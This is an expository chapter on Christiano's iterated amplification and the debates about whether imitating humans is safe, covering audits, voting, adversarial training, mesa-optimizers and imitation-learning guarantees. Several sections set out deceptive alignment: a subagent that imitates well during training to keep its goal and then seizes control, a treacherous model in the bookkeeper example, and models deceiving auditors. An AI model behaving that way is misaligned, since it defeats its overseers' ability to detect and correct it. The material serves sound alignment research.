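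Errors can also multiply within a single question. If the system finds an item's place after 32 shuffles purely by splitting, its answer depends on 16 answers about 2 shuffles. If each of those is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, the final answer is right 85% of the time. Christiano and colleagues saw a mild form of this. The team was slightly less accurate on each level of question than the model was on the level below, and the model always lagged behind the team it was copying. The losses stayed small, probably in part because the trained model doesn't have to split questions and can learn a more direct method.

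*Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, addresses the worry about a hundred rounds of imitation. It agrees that imitation could lose many details and leave an agent only "mostly aligned", but says that a common misconception is that the method consists only of imitation and amplification. Imitation mainly gives each new model a starting point. Most of the assurance comes from rewarding the model for actions the team approves of and making it explain how it chose them. A stronger overseer therefore examines each model afresh, rather than just trusting it to inherit its predecessor's good behaviour.

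A full examination takes a lot of work, so the team examines only a random sample of actions, as in a tax audit, and penalises any deception it finds very heavily. Let p be the chance that the team catches a deception, g the model's gain from an undetected deception, and L the penalty. The model gains from deception on average if (1 − p)g is greater than pL. If the team audits one action in 100 and always recognises deception, the penalty has to be more than 99 times the gain. If the team recognises only one in ten of the deceptions it audits, the penalty has to be more than 999 times the gain. No penalty is large enough to deter deceptions that the team can never recognise.

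The new model is meant to be weaker than the team that examines it. The FAQ describes each round as two steps forward and one step back. A stronger auditor still needs to know how the model reasoned, and the FAQ concedes that nothing guarantees that the model's explanations are true. It argues that honesty is probably the easiest way to pass a thorough audit, because a false story has to fit every detail. It lists getting understandable descriptions of a model's reasoning as a major open problem, and the one Christiano was mostly working on.

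His other hope was that corrigibility would repair itself, as in his picture of a crater. A cautious assistant would want to become better at noticing its own mistakes. Suppose each round adds one percentage point of error, and oversight then removes a tenth of all the error that has built up. The error never goes above 9 points. If oversight removes nothing, the error reaches 50 points after fifty rounds. The long-run result depends much more on whether somebody can find old errors than on how small the new ones are. Christiano acknowledged that corrigibility might not be learnable or stable, and said he would then be far more pessimistic about the whole plan.

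### Yudkowsky's challenge

Yudkowsky (2018), in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, complained that he couldn't find one consistent version of the method that worked, and that whenever Christiano answered one objection, the answer seemed to make another difficulty worse. In replies added throughout the text, Christiano agreed that the problems were real and largely agreed with how Yudkowsky described them, but disagreed about how hard they were.

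Yudkowsky first argued that a system made of well-meaning parts need not be well-meaning itself. He adapted John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows rules that let the room hold a conversation in Chinese. The man can't use the room to order the food he likes, because he doesn't understand its replies. In the same way, thousands of good people who each handle a fragment can't use their good values to guide a plan that none of them understands. In his challenge about copies who each stop after one day, the copies had to invent Hessian-free optimization, a technique for training neural networks that has no simple everyday metaphor. He thought they could do so only by mechanically running something they couldn't judge.

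Christiano replied that he thought misalignment came from particular pressures, such as a search for whatever scores well on a flawed measure. He wanted to start with weak agents that contain no such search, combine them without adding one, and repeat, so he wasn't assuming that a team is good whenever its members are. He agreed that the method would fail if the only way to make the team more capable was to add a harmful search. He thought the disagreement was about how far people can break thinking into parts, and he wanted to settle it with experiments on simpler tasks.

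Yudkowsky also rejected the comparison with AlphaGo. A Go program can train on its own search indefinitely because the final score shows whether it is improving. He instead compared amplification to a network that plays slightly better if it runs for longer, and that learns to reach its later states more quickly, with no information about who wins. Such a network can become only as good as it would have become by running forever. Christiano accepted the comparison with this network. He wrote that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually.

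Their sharpest exchange was about the fidelity of the imitation. Yudkowsky thought the method's most interesting idea was that an exact imitation of a good person is exactly as safe as that person. Ordinary training can't offer this assurance. If developers train an AI to write programs that solve a Rubik's Cube, they can easily check that a program solves the cube, but not that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send signals to mobile phones. An exact imitation of a trustworthy programmer would never add such a hidden function.

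An inexact imitation of a person might keep that person's good character, depending on how it is inexact. Yudkowsky was fairly comfortable with a copy of Christiano that was exactly like him except for being five IQ points less intelligent. He was not at all comfortable with a copy that people merely couldn't tell apart from Christiano, because it could do anything harmful that people can't detect. He added that exact imitation is harder than superior performance. For example, a program that plays Go exactly like a historical master is harder to build than one that beats him. An AI that could imitate people well enough to keep their good character, even inside a vast bureaucracy, would probably have to be extremely capable already, in which case the developers would need a safe superintelligence before they could begin.

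Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was not plausible, and said he had never planned to rely on it. He would look for hidden functions using an overseer that was smarter than the model and had some access to its reasoning. He would use other techniques to find situations where the model might fail badly. The model could then imitate poorly and make mistakes "all over the place", as long as none of them came from a search for something harmful. He wrote that if Yudkowsky convinced him that either part of this plan was impossible, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed".

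They also disagreed about how much human work would be needed. In an earlier conversation, Christiano had suggested training a million different predictors, so that at least one would be honest, and testing them against real people wherever their predictions differed. Yudkowsky estimated that this might take 14 million samples, each a day of somebody's thinking, or about 38,000 years of work. Christiano thought a few samples per dishonest predictor might be enough, but he had become pessimistic about the approach for other reasons. He also said that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly make a safe system uncompetitive.

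In the comments, Christiano objected to picturing a weak overseer facing a far more intelligent machine. He argued that developers would first train a slightly less capable system and could use it to oversee the next one, so the gap would always be small. Another commenter guessed Yudkowsky would answer that the first model must already be a powerful learner, so it could already contain a search with aims of its own. If so, developers would have no safe overseer to start with. Neither side had an experiment that could decide this, and the five puzzles, published later that year, did not address it.

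Yudkowsky concluded that the method could not produce a safe and powerful AI unless a safe superintelligence already existed. He still recommended giving Christiano as much money as Christiano could use, because few ideas directly addressed any part of the alignment problem.

### Voting, attacks and rare disasters

Christiano's replies depended on fixes he had been working on since 2016. One was reliability amplification, the majority voting that could also protect HCH from random errors. Voting among three independent copies that each err 1% of the time cuts the error rate to about 0.03%, but it does not correct a flaw that all the copies share.

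Voting also has to reduce the failure rate by more than amplification raises it. Suppose Hugh makes ten calls and one bad reply spoils the result. If the model fails 1% of the time, the team fails 9.6% of the time. A majority vote among three such teams brings this down to 2.6%, which is still worse than 1%, and the next round raises it further. If the model starts with a failure rate of 0.1%, the same two steps bring it down to 0.03%, and further rounds reduce it further. With these numbers, the starting failure rate has to be below about 0.35% for repeated rounds to reduce it. Christiano argued more generally that the improvement from voting outweighs the errors added by amplification if the initial error is small enough.

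Open-ended decisions are harder to vote on than sums, because several answers may be good. Christiano proposed that three agents discuss the question, each suggest an action, and then vote for every suggestion they approve of. The system picks at random among the suggestions with the most votes. This works only if good agents can recognise good suggestions better than chance. If an action is the first step of a long plan, the agents also have to agree on the plan, so that the other two can continue it if the one who devised it fails. The agents need roughly equal abilities too, because two honest people can't safely outvote a dishonest superintelligence that is able to persuade them.

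Security amplification is Christiano's name for the other repair, which splits up inputs so that attacks on the copies become harder to find with each round. To say how hard, he defined the complexity of a question Q as

k(Q) = −log µ(Q),

where µ(Q) is the probability that a person would come up with Q if asked to pick questions at random, using a mixture of strategies. A good attack should be complex, because few people would hit on it by chance. If the system always splits a complex question into simpler ones, and if all sufficiently simple questions are safe, then no copy ever has to read anything dangerous.

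Developers could test part of this directly. Christiano estimated that one person can write about 200,000 test questions a year, at 30 seconds each. Testing 100 million would therefore take 500 years of work, although he thought deliberate attackers would find failures ten to a thousand times more often than random testers. He felt fairly safe assuming that 100 million random questions would not contain a successful attack on a careful, well-briefed person, but unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰ questions. The argument also requires that splitting a question always produces simpler ones. He didn't prove this, and he expected somebody to find a better definition of complexity.

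The remaining failures come from the trained model rather than from Hugh. Christiano considered worst-case performance one of the most likely reasons that aligning systems built with machine learning might prove impossible. He looked to three existing fields for help. In adversarial training, one system searches for inputs that make another fail, and developers train the second system on those inputs. In verification, researchers try to prove that no such inputs exist. In transparency research, they try to infer a model's reasoning from its internal workings. Christiano thought an amplified overseer made all three more promising, because it could recognise a disastrous output and might understand the model better than a person would.

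Each of these techniques has a serious gap. If finding each new failure takes twice as long as finding the last, testers will stop long before they have found all the failures that will occur in real use. Verification needs a precise statement of what counts as a disaster, and in this setting the only such standard is the overseer's judgment. Transparency can mislead, because developers who keep removing the faults they can understand may end up with a model whose remaining faults are all ones they can't understand.

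Hubinger's comparison also covers when to look for these failures. The team can inspect the model between periods of training, but by then the model may have learned to hide its reasoning. The team can instead make its judgment part of training, which pushes the model away from deception throughout but may also teach it to pass inspection without being safe.

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) describes an experiment with a filter meant to block story continuations in which someone gets hurt. Hired testers, some using a tool to help them, searched for harmful passages that the filter let through, and the researchers trained the filter on those passages. This roughly doubled the time testers needed to find another failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. Adversarial training was useful here, but the filter was still far from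 perfectly reliable.

### What became of the method

OpenAI had planned to replace the script with real people. In 2021 a team there, including Christiano, trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole books. The model summarised short passages, then summarised groups of summaries, until one summary covered the book. People wrote and compared summaries of single pieces, so they could supervise the training without reading entire books. The model learned by imitating the summaries people wrote and from a reward based on their preferences. This filled two of the gaps in the 2018 experiment. But the results matched human-written summaries for only about 5% of books. A fixed procedure also divided the text, so the project did not test whether a person or model could find a good way to split a difficult problem.

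Security amplification attracted much less attention. One reader who searched LessWrong for it years later found a single passing mention in three years. The same reader suspected that a bureaucracy of well-behaved agents might not behave well.

Later work has made more use of voting. *Error correction works with above-chance oracles and decorrelated checks* discusses MAKER, a 2025 system that splits a long task into tiny steps and has several samples from a language model vote on each one. It completed more than a million steps without an error. That is far more than the volunteers in Ought's relay managed, and it supports the claim that many small, checked steps can add up to long, reliable work. But the task had definite right answers that a program could check. With less certain checks, voting works only if checkers accept right answers more often than wrong ones and don't make the same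 mistakes as each other, but copies of one language model often make the same mistakes.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* presents a method for combining several different models, related to Christiano's voting scheme. If more than half of the models are safe, the combination has a safety guarantee even when an adversary controls the others. How well the method works depends on how much the safe models' outputs overlap, and it can decline to answer. The presenter had no method for getting the safe models. Christiano's loop was supposed to provide them by using each trusted model to help train the next.

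Other parts of the method are still used on their own. MONA keeps the overseer's approval and the short horizon without the repeated rounds. Developers also increasingly combine several imperfect safeguards, hoping that one will catch what another misses. Dung and Mai ask in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* whether such safeguards fail independently. The same question applies to iterated amplification, whose votes, audits and search for rare disasters all depend on one overseer's judgment and on models trained to share it.

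## The dispute over whether a good imitator of humans can be dangerous

To predict what someone will do after a week of thought, a system has to anticipate their plans, and the most efficient way to do that may be to plan as well. This is a problem for every design that relies on prediction being safer than goal pursuit, because the predictor might itself contain the kind of goal-directed agent that Christiano wanted to avoid.

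### The planner inside the predictor

Jessica Taylor, an AI safety researcher, saw an advantage in building on short-term predictions of people. Designers can check a prediction of what someone will type in the next minute against what the person actually types, so training can correct the system's errors even if it starts with a somewhat mistaken picture of people. If an AI instead tries to infer someone's true values from their behaviour, no test can show whether it has got them right, so the designers need a correct theory of human thinking at the first attempt.

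Taylor also recorded a worry of Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. In her paraphrase, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Before anyone trusts a system to predict people's plans, they need some account of why it succeeds.
2. It won't succeed by simulating a brain in physical detail, which would take far too much computing.
3. It may succeed by inferring what a person wants to achieve, then using its own planning ability to find a way to achieve it.
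4. Nobody fully understands how such planning should work, and researchers who study it run into unsolved problems in decision theory, the theory of rational choice.
5. So nobody can be confident that the predictions will be right.

Another participant thought that an ordinary learned model would be enough. They argued that rough models of people already predict much of what people do, and that a system shouldn't need built-in planning to predict planners, just as it can predict the weather without containing any. Taylor agreed that training might produce a planner that nobody had designed or understood, and this was her worry. She argued that a system predicting her answer to a hard mathematical question might have to split the question into parts, as she would. It would waste most of its computation unless it chose useful parts, and a system that could choose them would be planning at least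 as competently as she does, perhaps by steps that no person would recognise.

She found this clear when a person thinks for two weeks, but less clear when they think for one minute, where recognising patterns may be enough. This favours recording people in short sittings, as HCH does. The benefit shrinks under iterated amplification, because the distilled model has to predict the combined result of many sittings at once.

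Taylor imagined a system that plans very well but is mediocre at working out people's goals. It could predict accurately throughout training and later produce a competent plan for the wrong goal. She concluded that a very accurate predictor is safe, but a somewhat accurate one may not be. In the extreme case, the predictor contains an agent that predicts correctly except when a wrong prediction would serve its own ends. Taylor was not fully convinced by the argument but tried to state it as strongly as she could.

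Yudkowsky had sketched a more alarming version in 2008, which Cohen and Hutter restate in their 2025 defence of imitation learning:

1. Good prediction sometimes requires choosing what to attend to and what to think about.
2. Those choices serve a goal, namely an accurate prediction.
3. Most goals are easiest to reach with complete control over humanity and its resources.
4. The part of the system that directs attention will notice this and seek control.

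Cohen and Hutter reject the last step. This part of the system, which they call a subagent, needs a model of what its choices do. In its experience, its choices have only affected a computation that ends when the prediction comes out, so a model limited to that computation explains everything the subagent has observed. A model in which its choices also change things on Earth has to add a connection the subagent has never observed, so Occam's razor counts against it.

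One could reply that a predictor of people must understand the Earth, including the computer it runs on. Cohen and Hutter answer that this requires knowing only what the computer actually does, whereas a planner has to know what would happen if the computer did something else. They also consider leaks, in which a hardware fault lets a computation affect the outside world. A first leak would have to occur, and engineers work hard to prevent accidental ones.

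Whether the subagent's choices have had visible outside effects depends on the system's design. Under counterfactual oversight, the system keeps learning while it acts, so its earlier outputs affect the situations it later has to predict. One commenter on imitation learning imagined a system that makes some bad predictions now in order to install surveillance that makes people easier to predict later.

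In 2023 Yudkowsky argued that a system that can simulate a person reasoning from ends to means must contain that ability itself. Cohen and Hutter reply that a planning routine needs a goal, a list of available actions and an account of what those actions do. If the routine works out which emails a manufacturer would send to buy parts, the result is a plan in the computer's memory, and no emails are sent. They argue that the routine would be dangerous only if it treated that memory as the thing it acts on, which predicting human planning does not require.

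This argument is convincing when people only read the predictor's output. But a copycat agent carries out whatever it predicts, so it does send the emails. Its safety then depends on whether it inferred the person's goal correctly, which was Taylor's concern.

### Copying a planner slightly wrong

In January 2019 the machine learning researcher David Krueger made the argument explicit in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*:

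1. A flexible model that favours simple explanations, trained to imitate human decisions, should learn a good approximation of the process behind them, and that process involves planning.
2. The approximation will not be exactly right.
3. Imitation might therefore produce an AI whose planning serves the wrong ends, and such an AI would probably have instrumental goals and be dangerous.

In Krueger's example, a person plans over a limited period and the AI learns to plan without that limit. Suppose a bookkeeper never plans beyond the end of the quarter. If every recorded task ends within a quarter, a planner with no time limit fits the record as well as she does, and it may be simpler to describe. It would plan differently from her on a three-year project.

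Krueger was unsure how much the issue mattered. He noted that mistakes in the copy may be fairly harmless and that designers could choose a type of model that doesn't plan. He also pointed out that people may act on information the AI lacks, in which case what it learns could look very different.

In the discussion of his own plan to imitate people, Cohen replied to Krueger that the hypothesis that the person being imitated is a superhuman planner with some goal would be ruled out almost at once. For most goals, such a planner would take over the world or do something similarly drastic, and the person did nothing of the kind. Cohen thought a hypothesis of human-like planning towards a slightly wrong goal might survive, but he did not see how "dangerously powerful planning" could.

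Krueger called this a very good argument and said he was still deciding how decisive it was. He pictured neural networks learning through sudden insights, which they then refine. A network might first learn to plan in general and only later add the limits and shortcuts that people use. In between, it would go through a dangerous period when it could plan but did not yet plan as a human does.

Cohen's reply is strongest against planners much more capable than the person being imitated, because their choices would constantly differ from hers, even on ordinary invoices. It is weaker against a planner of about her ability with no time limit. She never had the chance to take over anything, so the record doesn't show what such a planner would do if it had one. Krueger's dangerous period is easier to investigate, since developers can save copies of a network throughout training and test how far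 ahead each one plans.

In their 2025 paper, Cohen and Hutter answer a somewhat different version of the argument. As they restate it, doing something optimally is often a simpler idea than doing it as a human would, so the imitator may model some human actions as optimal and then act optimally itself. They object that a predictor has to fit the whole record of human behaviour, and a model in which people act like people in most situations but optimally in a few special ones would be oddly complicated. No person has ever acted optimally in the relevant sense, which would include seizing the world's resources just to be sure of success. Even someone who agonises for hours over the wording of a paper is easy to distinguish from an agent that would do that.

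A commenter on Krueger's post proposed a different defence, based on discriminators like Eva in Christiano's "meeting halfway". Suppose the person being imitated accepts correction, and no discriminator of a certain strength can tell the imitator from her. Then the imitator would accept correction too, because if it resisted, its actions would differ from hers and a discriminator would notice. A discriminator would need little intelligence to see that she wouldn't take over the laboratory by force, so an imitator that did so would be easy to catch.

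Subtle plans are harder to catch, so the commenter wanted a discriminator that could also inspect the imitator's internal workings, unlike the discriminators in generative adversarial networks, which see only outputs. The commenter argued that recognising a bad plan should be no harder than inventing it. Krueger replied that he didn't expect anyone to achieve indistinguishable imitation on a deadline. He was concerned about what would happen when people tried to build imitators in the coming decades.

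### An objective of its own

Later in 2019, Evan Hubinger and four co-authors called the planner inside the model a "mesa-optimizer" in *Risks from learned optimization in advanced machine learning systems*. The term refers to a trained model that itself searches for actions serving some objective, which may differ from the training objective. Krueger added a note to his post saying that imitating any planning process seemed especially likely to produce a mesa-optimizer.

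The most worrying case is deceptive alignment. Cohen and Hutter adapt the argument for it to imitation:

1. Many models fit a person's recorded actions. One simply simulates the person, while another contains a subagent with a goal of its own.
2. The subagent knows that it is part of a program running on Earth, that training alters the program when it imitates badly, and that its outputs will affect the world after training.
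3. It therefore imitates well during training, to keep its goal intact.
4. After training, it pursues the goal, taking control of humanity if it can.
5. So training might produce a dangerous model that scores as well as a safe one.

The conclusion is only that training might produce the second model. According to Cohen and Hutter, Hubinger and his co-authors never argued that training was more likely to produce the second model than the first, and their examples came from reinforcement learning. Hubinger has said that their position applies to any kind of machine learning. Cohen and Hutter reply that an analysis of one algorithm isn't evidence about another.

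They also dispute the second premise. Training creates a subagent only because it helps the network predict. To help, the subagent doesn't need to know that anything exists after the current prediction, or have a view about which part of the world "it" is. A chess program picks good moves without such a view. A subagent with all three beliefs is therefore more complicated, and less likely to arise, than the argument implies.

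Cohen and Hutter also object to the third premise. Some part of the network must work out what the person would do, and during training the subagent's only useful job is to approve the answer, but "a rock could do that". They expect training to replace the subagent with something that always approves, or to put its parameters to better use, such as spotting exceptions. If the same parameters serve both purposes, the unused ability should fade. They compare this to a network that learns to identify the subject of a picture and the artist of a recording, then gets worse at recognising artists when it is trained only on pictures.

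Cohen and Hutter concede that this argument isn't conclusive, because it depends on how future networks work. The argument also has a gap. If the subagent approves every answer by a wide margin, small changes to its parameters may not affect the score at all, so training on the score would leave them unchanged. Something else would then have to remove the subagent, such as a preference for simpler models or competition for the same parameters. Only experiments on actual networks can show how strong those pressures are.

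### Asking when the models disagree

The guarantee that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved in 2021 holds even if training produces a mesa-optimizer. It limits what the mesa-optimizer could accomplish, because the imitator queries the person it is imitating when its plausible models of that person disagree.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* defines "plausible" by ranking the models according to how probable they are, given what the person has done so far. The model in place n counts as plausible if

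w(πₙ) ≥ α · Σ w(πₘ), with the sum running over places m = 1 to n.

Here w is a model's current probability, or weight, and α is a small number that the designers choose. Suppose four models of the bookkeeper remain:

| Model | Weight | Pay the invoice | Query it | Send the money abroad |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| B | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
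| D | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With α at 0.05, only models A and B are plausible. The imitator takes the lower of their two probabilities for each action, so it pays with probability 0.60, queries with probability 0.05, and asks the bookkeeper with the remaining probability, 0.35. With α at 0.005, all four models are plausible. No action has a positive probability under all of them, so the imitator always asks the bookkeeper.

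Suppose model D is treacherous and has predicted her perfectly until today. It can't send the money abroad, because the other models assign that action no probability. It can only force a question to her, and when she answers by paying the invoice, D's weight falls to zero.

If C is the true model, an α of 0.05 is too large because it leaves C out of the plausible set. The paper recommends setting α a few orders of magnitude below the true model's initial weight, which the designers have to estimate. A smaller α is safer but leads to more questions.

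Cohen and colleagues tried the method in a simulated travel agency, where an employee recommends restaurants to three clients. The employee chooses four features of each recommendation, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, at random with probabilities that suit the client. A client quits if the recommendations clearly don't follow the right probabilities. The imitator started with about half a million models of the employee, one of which was true. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times on average, or for roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client ever quit.

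In comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post about the paper, Christiano described a case that shows how many questions the method could need. There are N models, one of them true, and N important decisions. At each decision, one model disagrees with all the others. The dissenting model is false at every decision but one, where it is the true model and all the others recommend the same catastrophe. The imitator can't tell which decision that is, so it has to ask every time. The number of questions can therefore grow as one divided by the true model's initial weight. Christiano thought this weight was probably below 2^(−10¹⁴) for a human being, which would make the number of questions absurdly large.

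Cohen accepted the example but thought it was nothing like the real world. Most false models would make ordinary mistakes, so the first few observations would rule out huge numbers of them. After that, the result would depend on how much weight the treacherous models had compared with the true one.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment, then sketched a method for a person who always makes the same choice in the same situation. Let δ be a lower limit on the true model's weight, and ε an upper limit on the total weight of the treacherous models. The system discards every model lighter than δ. For a choice between two actions, it acts if one has more than ε extra weight behind it, or if no remaining model supports the other, and otherwise it asks. The number of questions is then roughly

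log(1/ε) + ε/δ.

Early on, each question removes about half of the remaining weight. Once only about ε is left, there are at most about ε/δ models remaining, and each question removes at least one. If ε is a thousandth and δ a millionth, this comes to about a thousand questions.

Christiano agreed that this settled the number of questions for such a person, but he saw a significant chance that ε/δ was 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) or more. He added that practical systems mostly run one model rather than a collection, and that running many could take far too much compute. He also said that waiting for an answer may not be safe if all the well-behaved systems stop to ask at the same moment. Even a faithful simulation of HCH probably wouldn't be aligned, in his view, though he still thought producing one this way would be noteworthy.

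The theorem is sound, but its usefulness depends on ε/δ, and nobody has measured that ratio for a real learning system. Kosoy was more optimistic than Christiano that a well-chosen prior would keep the ratio manageable.

### Whether a person would do it

Cohen and Hutter also give a short positive argument for the safety of imitation:

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. Very few humans who did would cause or allow everyone to die.
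3. An imitator that did both would therefore be a very poor imitation of any human, and easy to tell from one.
4. An advanced imitator will probably imitate humans well.
5. So an advanced imitator would very probably not cause human extinction.

Taylor could accept all of this because she agreed that a very accurate predictor is safe. She worried about predictors that don't satisfy the fourth premise.

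In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Cohen and Hutter's paper, one reader disputed the first premise. The critic argued that people have never controlled humanity because they weren't able to, which is weak evidence of what they would do if they were. A defender replied that most people don't seek ever more power, and that someone with $10 million has little reason to take large risks to reach $10 trillion. The critic said they would be surprised if fewer than one person in ten would take the $10 trillion without other people's broad consent, given the chance. Neither cited any data, and none exists for power on that scale.

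The critic thought imitators were probably safe because they would be weak, but he considered weakness a poor safeguard in the long run. This objection is especially awkward for Christiano because his later designs are meant to turn imitations of ordinary people into a system far more capable than any person. Even if an exact copy of the bookkeeper is as harmless as she is, nobody has observed what she would do with a billion assistants.

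Another reader pointed out that some people want mass death or human extinction. The defender expected that such people would not train the most powerful models. In Christiano's designs, the risk depends on who is chosen as Hugh.

Cohen and Hutter also answer an argument they find in a 2022 short story by the writer Gwern Branwen:

1. A system that imitates human writing comes to treat its own recent output as the beginning of a story about a superintelligent AI.
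2. It continues in the way it expects the story to go.
3. In the story, the AI takes over the world and humanity dies out.
4. So the system does the same.

They think the first premise is unlikely unless somebody sets the system up that way, as the makers of ChaosGPT did. Even then, the system is predicting a human author, and human authors don't know how to take over the world. The story would describe a takeover only in general terms, and carrying out that description would not produce one. This reply depends on the system writing only what a human author could have written. It also doesn't rule out smaller harms, such as the damage a system writing a villain's part could do with an email account.

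### Predicting people can be harder than being one

Some people assumed that a system trained on human writing could become only as intelligent as the writers. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argued against this:

1. Developers train language models to give as much probability as possible to the next word of human text.
2. Predicting what a person will write can take more ability than writing it.
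3. So the training task is different from being a human, and harder.
4. It would therefore be surprising if a system that did the task well thought as humans do.

One of his examples is a list in which each entry gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. The writer picks 53 and 61, multiplies them, and writes "3,233, 53, 61". A predictor sees 3,233 first and has to factor it. With large enough primes, no known method can do this, though the writer still only has to multiply. Similarly, a scientist writes up a result after running the experiment, while a predictor has to guess the result. People spend days on a text that the model must predict word by word as it reads.

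The same difference appears in human errors. A person makes mistakes without trying to, but a predictor has to know which mistakes that person will make. Yudkowsky compared the predictor to an actress who plays someone so well that she gets all their slips right, though she may be much less prone to error than her character.

Readers mostly accepted the second premise and objected to what followed. One pointed out that people also face tasks without a ceiling, such as predicting what they are about to see. Predicting text almost perfectly is harder than predicting one's surroundings well enough to get by, but this comparison holds the two tasks to different standards. In the discussion of his post, Yudkowsky endorsed a more modest reading, that the prediction task keeps rewarding improvement past the human level. Others observed that a system trained on prediction needn't be a predictor in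 any deeper sense. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues similarly that, at the level where AI is a next-token predictor, people are predictors of their next sensation.

The modest reading is enough to refute the claim that imitators are safe because they can't become smarter than people, but it doesn't show that they are dangerous. The actress does no harm if she only ever performs the part. For her superior ability to be dangerous, she must also have aims of her own and a reason to depart from the script, which raises the question of mesa-optimizers again.

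### Which comes first

Christiano took up the question again in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). Yudkowsky was fairly confident that nobody could train powerful systems by imitating human thoughts, because too much of human thinking is hidden. Christiano found this plausible but not obvious. He thought five years of progress in language models had made it more likely that imitating human thought would be economically competitive by the time AI transformed the world, and he put the chance at something like 50-50.

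In the same post, Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky on a point that counts against imitation. If he trained a system on examples of what he would do if he were trying to be nice, he thought it would eventually be more likely to learn to imitate the physical process that produced the examples than to learn to be nice in general.

Yudkowsky answered in the comments that imitating human thoughts can produce powerful systems, but that in the limit the result is a mesa-optimizer that works out how to imitate people. Christiano replied that what matters is whether a misaligned mesa-optimizer arrives before or after superhuman behaviour. He distinguished two ways in which a system could both imitate and optimize:

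- **The optimizer is upstream of the imitation.** The system is searching for ways to achieve something, and it imitates people because the search has found that this works.
- **The optimizer is downstream of the imitation.** The system plans because it is imitating people, and people plan.

Christiano thought existing language models looked strongly like the downstream kind, because it was much easier to get them to solve a problem by having them imitate a person solving it than by giving them a text whose next word they could predict only by solving it. In the example of the primes, a downstream model does better when it writes out a person's attempts to divide 3,233 by 2, 3, 5 and so on than when it has to give the factors immediately. He counted each stronger system that still worked this way as weak evidence that any change to the upstream kind would come later than Yudkowsky expected,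 and he invited Yudkowsky to make predictions they could check.

Kosoy expected the change to come eventually. A human brain takes a very long description, so a learner that prefers short descriptions gives little weight to a direct model of a brain. A cleverer reasoner could infer what brains are like from facts about the rest of the world, such as how evolution shaped people. A hypothesis that contains such a reasoner might therefore do better than a direct model, and she gave reasons to think that the reasoner would have to be an agent. She predicted that the change would come before AI could do any task that needs reasoning this sophisticated. She could not name a concrete task that would mark the point, but she found it very plausible that the models of 2022 had not reached it.

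Another participant thought her conclusion depended on whether training favours short descriptions or fast computation. Simple search procedures tend to be slow, so a preference for speed would disfavour them. A third replied that ordinary training doesn't reward speed as long as the computation fits in the network, but common techniques do favour simplicity.

Somebody also asked whether superhuman behaviour already requires an optimizer, which would mean that the optimizer comes first, as Yudkowsky argued. Christiano answered that a fast imitation of subhuman performance can be superhuman, and so can an imitation of a person with help. Iterated amplification depends on this, since it is supposed to get superhuman work out of imitation before the imitator starts to optimize for something else. Christiano expected real systems to mix imitation and optimization, and he did not think anybody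 could settle the proportions by argument alone.

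## What large language models show about predicting and imitating people

Language models are the first large test of Christiano's designs, because developers train them to predict people. A base model is a language model that has had only the first stage of training, on a vast amount of mostly human text. It gives a probability to each possible next word, and training lowers the average of

−log Q(next word | the text so far).

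This is the divergence D(P ‖ Q), where P is the distribution of human text, plus a constant that the model can't change. The model writes by sampling a word from its prediction, adding it to the text and repeating. A base model is therefore a copycat agent whose actions are words.

The copycat was supposed to imitate one user, but a base model learns from the text of millions of authors, so it has to infer from the text so far what kind of author it is copying. Suppose 90 bookkeepers in 100 make a mistake on 1% of their invoices, and the other 10 make one on half of theirs. Before seeing any of a bookkeeper's work, a good predictor gives a 5.9% chance of a mistake on the first invoice. If it samples a mistake, the text now looks more like a careless bookkeeper's, and the chance that it makes another on the next invoice rises to about 43%. A careful bookkeeper who makes one mistake still has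 only a 1% chance of making another on the next invoice.

The text is also a poor substitute for the judgments Christiano wanted. Hugh, his imagined overseer, would rate actions after long thought. People publish jokes, sales pitches and lies as well as their considered opinions, and they leave out most of the thinking behind what they write.

Developers then usually fine-tune the base model on conversations written or chosen by people they have hired. This stage is the closest to Christiano's designs because the developers choose whom to copy. Next, they use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that people rate highly or for completing tasks. Because both imitation and reinforcement learning shape the finished chatbot, its behaviour is only indirect evidence about either.

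### Predicting one person's answers

A digital twin is a model that stands in for a specific person. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reviews the main results. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues built agents from interviews and surveys, then tested them on questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, without showing them the participants' answers. The agents predicted those answers 86% as accurately as the participants reproduced them when they took the survey again. This is a fairer standard than perfect accuracy because people don't always repeat their answers. If a participant repeated 80% of their answers, for example, an agent meeting that 86% figure would match about 69% of them.

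Olivier Toubia and colleagues collected more than 500 answers from each participant for Twin-2K-500, a 2025 dataset. Their basic twins were 71.7% accurate, or 87.7% of the human benchmark, which implies that people matched their own earlier answers about 82% of the time. But the twins reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects tested. These effects are differences between groups, such as people choosing differently when the same option is described as a loss, and a twin can miss them even if it gets most individual answers right.

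*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* points out that a benchmark can show how well a digital twin predicts held-out answers without showing how many real people a researcher could stop asking. Similarly, in counterfactual oversight, the design in which predictions replace most consultations with Hugh, developers can't tell from a model's high accuracy in predicting Hugh how often they still need to consult him.

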